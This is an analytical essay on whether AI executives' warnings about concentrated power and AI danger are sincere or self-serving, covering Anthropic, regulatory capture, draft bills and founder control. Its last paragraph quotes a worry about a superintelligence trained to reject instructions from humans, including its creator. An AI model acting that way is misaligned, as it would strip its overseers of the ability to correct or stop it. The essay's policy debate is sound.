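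The National reported that Anthropic did not immediately respond to its request for comment, but Amodei answered a related accusation a week later. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported, citing unnamed people, that many at Anthropic thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills also mentioned an old slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quoted him saying that society should never sacrifice self-determination for "efficiency or security".

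He had mixed views on letting AI drive a car or design a drug, but he distinguished these from letting it govern people. He added that his opposition to AI companies usurping power also covered a company that took power and then gave it to an AI. This usefully adds to the argument about power concentration, because if one company trained the AI that governed everyone, the people who chose its values would have enormous influence even if they never gave another order.

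Mowshowitz disagreed with critics who think Anthropic secretly plans such a handover, writing in *AI #196* that "The Plan is No Plan". Having no plan would be less sinister than a plot, but a company could still drift into giving its AI more authority than anyone had decided it should have.

### Could the warnings be a corporate plot?

In October 2026, Alexander answered the cynics on Astral Codex Ten. He divided their theories into three kinds: companies talk about danger to make their products seem powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to achieve regulatory capture. He thought all three were clearly false.

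He argued first that experts with no stake in AI companies are just as worried. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey were academics without company affiliations, and 72 percent of all respondents wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions.

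This is strong evidence that the fear doesn't depend on corporate self-interest. It is weaker evidence about why an executive repeats it, since a company can make use of a fear that other people honestly hold. Sacks's defenders point out that some of the "independent" groups receive money from people who invested in AI companies, but this doesn't explain why Hinton and hundreds of academics share the fear. The survey was mainly about the danger from AI itself, so it isn't evidence that experts expect a few people to seize power.

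Alexander's second argument is that the executives voiced these fears before they had companies. On the call to slow down, he notes that in 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested that AI companies form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, kept asking how this would help them raise money and win. Amodei therefore didn't invent the idea of industry coordination to help a share sale nine years later.

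But an early fear can also be a reason to seek power. OpenAI's founders started it because they didn't trust Google with the technology, and Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic because he didn't trust its leaders to put safety first. Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that the executives never believed the warnings. The MisAnthropic signatories, who published their statement a month later, accuse Anthropic of seeking power "in the name of the greater good", and a history of sincere worry fits that accusation well.

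His third argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". The argument has some merit, because frightening the public is a dangerous way to sell a product. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Fortune (2026) reported a complaint that Amodei's warnings had encouraged hostility to AI, which was making it harder to build data centers.

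Despite its warnings about AI, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The sale shows that a company can talk about extinction and still become very rich. It doesn't show that fear helped, because Anthropic's fast-growing business is enough to explain investors' enthusiasm. Executives also pursue bad strategies fairly often, so the warnings could be a bid for power even if that would be a foolish plan.

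### Sincere people can benefit too

Alexander's rebuttal does not answer a narrower objection, which is that a person can honestly believe AI is dangerous and still benefit from the rules that belief leads them to support. Suppose a law requires audits that cost $20 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it on them, while a startup with $40 million would spend half. The law would put the startup in trouble whether the large company's chief executive supported it out of fear, greed or both.

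This makes the text of the law more important to a legislator than motive. A threshold that exempts small companies, such as the one in SB 1047, could remove most of the advantage in this example without anyone having to determine what Amodei thinks. If Anthropic opposed such an exemption, that would be better evidence for Sacks's charge than frightening essays are.

Sacks developed his own objection in August 2026, when Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favored a new body to test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait in line for driving licenses, and expected long delays, a Chinese victory and "pure regulatory capture". But delays that held up every model for years would hurt Anthropic too, so the charge of capture requires some reason to think Anthropic would get through testing faster or withstand the wait better than its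 competitors.

Restrictions can also concentrate power when nobody lobbied for them. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos model's hacking ability made it too dangerous to release, and shared it with 12 large technology and finance companies and about 40 other organizations so they could repair their defenses. In *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, Scorah and Petras (2026) agreed with the decision to warn others but objected that the company had invited no labor union or group that holds AI companies to account. Keeping the model from criminals left some of the world's most powerful companies with a capability that almost nobody else had. Cotra's proposed law requiring companies to sell the models they use internally would have reduced this advantage, but it would also have given criminals better tools.

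Public control has the same problem. The bill from Sanders and Casar would create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee AI. The agency could restrain an ambitious CEO, but it would answer to the president.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, and that leaked in September, shows how hard it can be to say whose power a rule increases. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that it would override state laws without putting a strong enough federal standard in their place. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a dangerous model and support the request with an independent evaluator's assessment. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin thought the draft would make it extremely hard for federal officials to stop any AI company, including Anthropic,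 from releasing a system. Someone more afraid of a president might see the court requirement as the draft's best feature, because it would keep officials from shutting down a company that had refused an illegal order.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company wanted national standards stronger than the state rules they replaced, and would revise the draft to leave the states more room. The bill fits the simple suspicion that a company prefers rules it can accept. It fits the usual idea of regulatory capture less well, because its protection against being blocked would have extended to Anthropic's competitors.

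### When AI companies accept the argument

In September 2026 Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, wrote that the team was founded on the idea that concentrated power is, in the long run, the largest and most serious category of risk from AI. He said the views in the post were his own, not OpenAI's. He prefers a balance to spreading power as widely as possible, because a world in which any malicious person could easily harm millions would also be dangerous. He thinks that, where possible, laws should strengthen individuals and small organizations, and collective restrictions should be narrow.

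The charge of paranoia is less plausible when the chief executive of one leading AI company and a team at its main competitor both take the worry seriously. Their concern doesn't make the worry much more likely to be true, because Ball and Amodei were mostly drawing on arguments that other people had already made, and repeating an argument doesn't make it stronger.

However, the motives behind the warnings become easier to question, because saying that AI could make its owner more powerful than a government also implies that it is an extraordinary product. Ball's emphasis on broad access also suits a company that sells AI to the public, and critics of Anthropic can use it against a rival. In his November post, Amodei made a similar accusation, saying that some AI chief executives repeat slogans about human control as "commercial and political positioning" without changing their products.

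One way to judge whether a company is sincere is to ask how often an insincere company would act the same way. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a company is sincere. If a sincere company would publish an essay on concentrated power 60 percent of the time and an insincere one 40 percent of the time, the essay raises your estimate only to 60 percent. If a sincere company would give up an important contract on principle 30 percent of the time and an insincere one 3 percent of the time, giving up the contract raises your estimate to about 91 percent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why giving up revenue is better evidence of sincerity than publishing an essay.

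Anthropic has made some sacrifices. In an exchange with Calvin, Amodei cited the company's clash with the Defense Department over autonomous weapons, the delayed release of Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these sacrifices were substantial. Calvin's contrary evidence included $500 billion in deals for computing power and the abandoned pledge to pause. Amodei remarked that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of his choices. He is right, and a critic who did so every time would make the charge impossible to disprove, like the conspiracy theories Cassam describes.

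The most relevant evidence would be limits on a company's own leaders, and Anthropic's record on this is less reassuring. The Dossier cites reports that its founders kept a permanent 50.1 percent of the votes after the share sale. Founders of technology companies often do this, and a group of founders is safer than one person. But in 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Brockman refused to give Musk even temporary majority control of OpenAI, because they thought whoever controlled the company might one day control much more. Amodei's warning about AI companies usurping power would be more convincing if outsiders could outvote the people who run Anthropic.

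### The government's position

The Trump administration has generally treated warnings about AI as an obstacle to American leadership. Axios described its 2025 approach as unwinding federal safety work and letting companies build. The administration has since relied on the voluntary accord that executives signed at the White House in September 2026, and the president opposes slowing AI down. Johnston says the idea that AI safety is a campaign of manipulation has influenced the White House.

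The administration has nevertheless shown that a government can put great pressure on AI companies without a new regulator. In November, Anthropic was still fighting it in court over demands that the company drop some restrictions on the military's use of its models. Mowshowitz also reports that President Trump intervened to reinstate Huang at Nvidia after the stock market fell. Neither episode comes close to a coup, and Trump may have wanted only a stable stock market. But both support nonplus's view that a government can restrain a company more easily than anyone can restrain the government. People who worry only about Anthropic's ambitions, as Sacks mostly does, ignore the larger part of nonplus's estimate.

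Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, has lately warned of AI takeover himself. On December 1 Freedom Bunker quoted him as saying that his biggest worry was a company that trains a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject instructions from humans, "including its creator". He called this a recipe for Frankenstein. His concern is reasonable, but the obedience he prefers would also be useful to a chief executive planning a coup.
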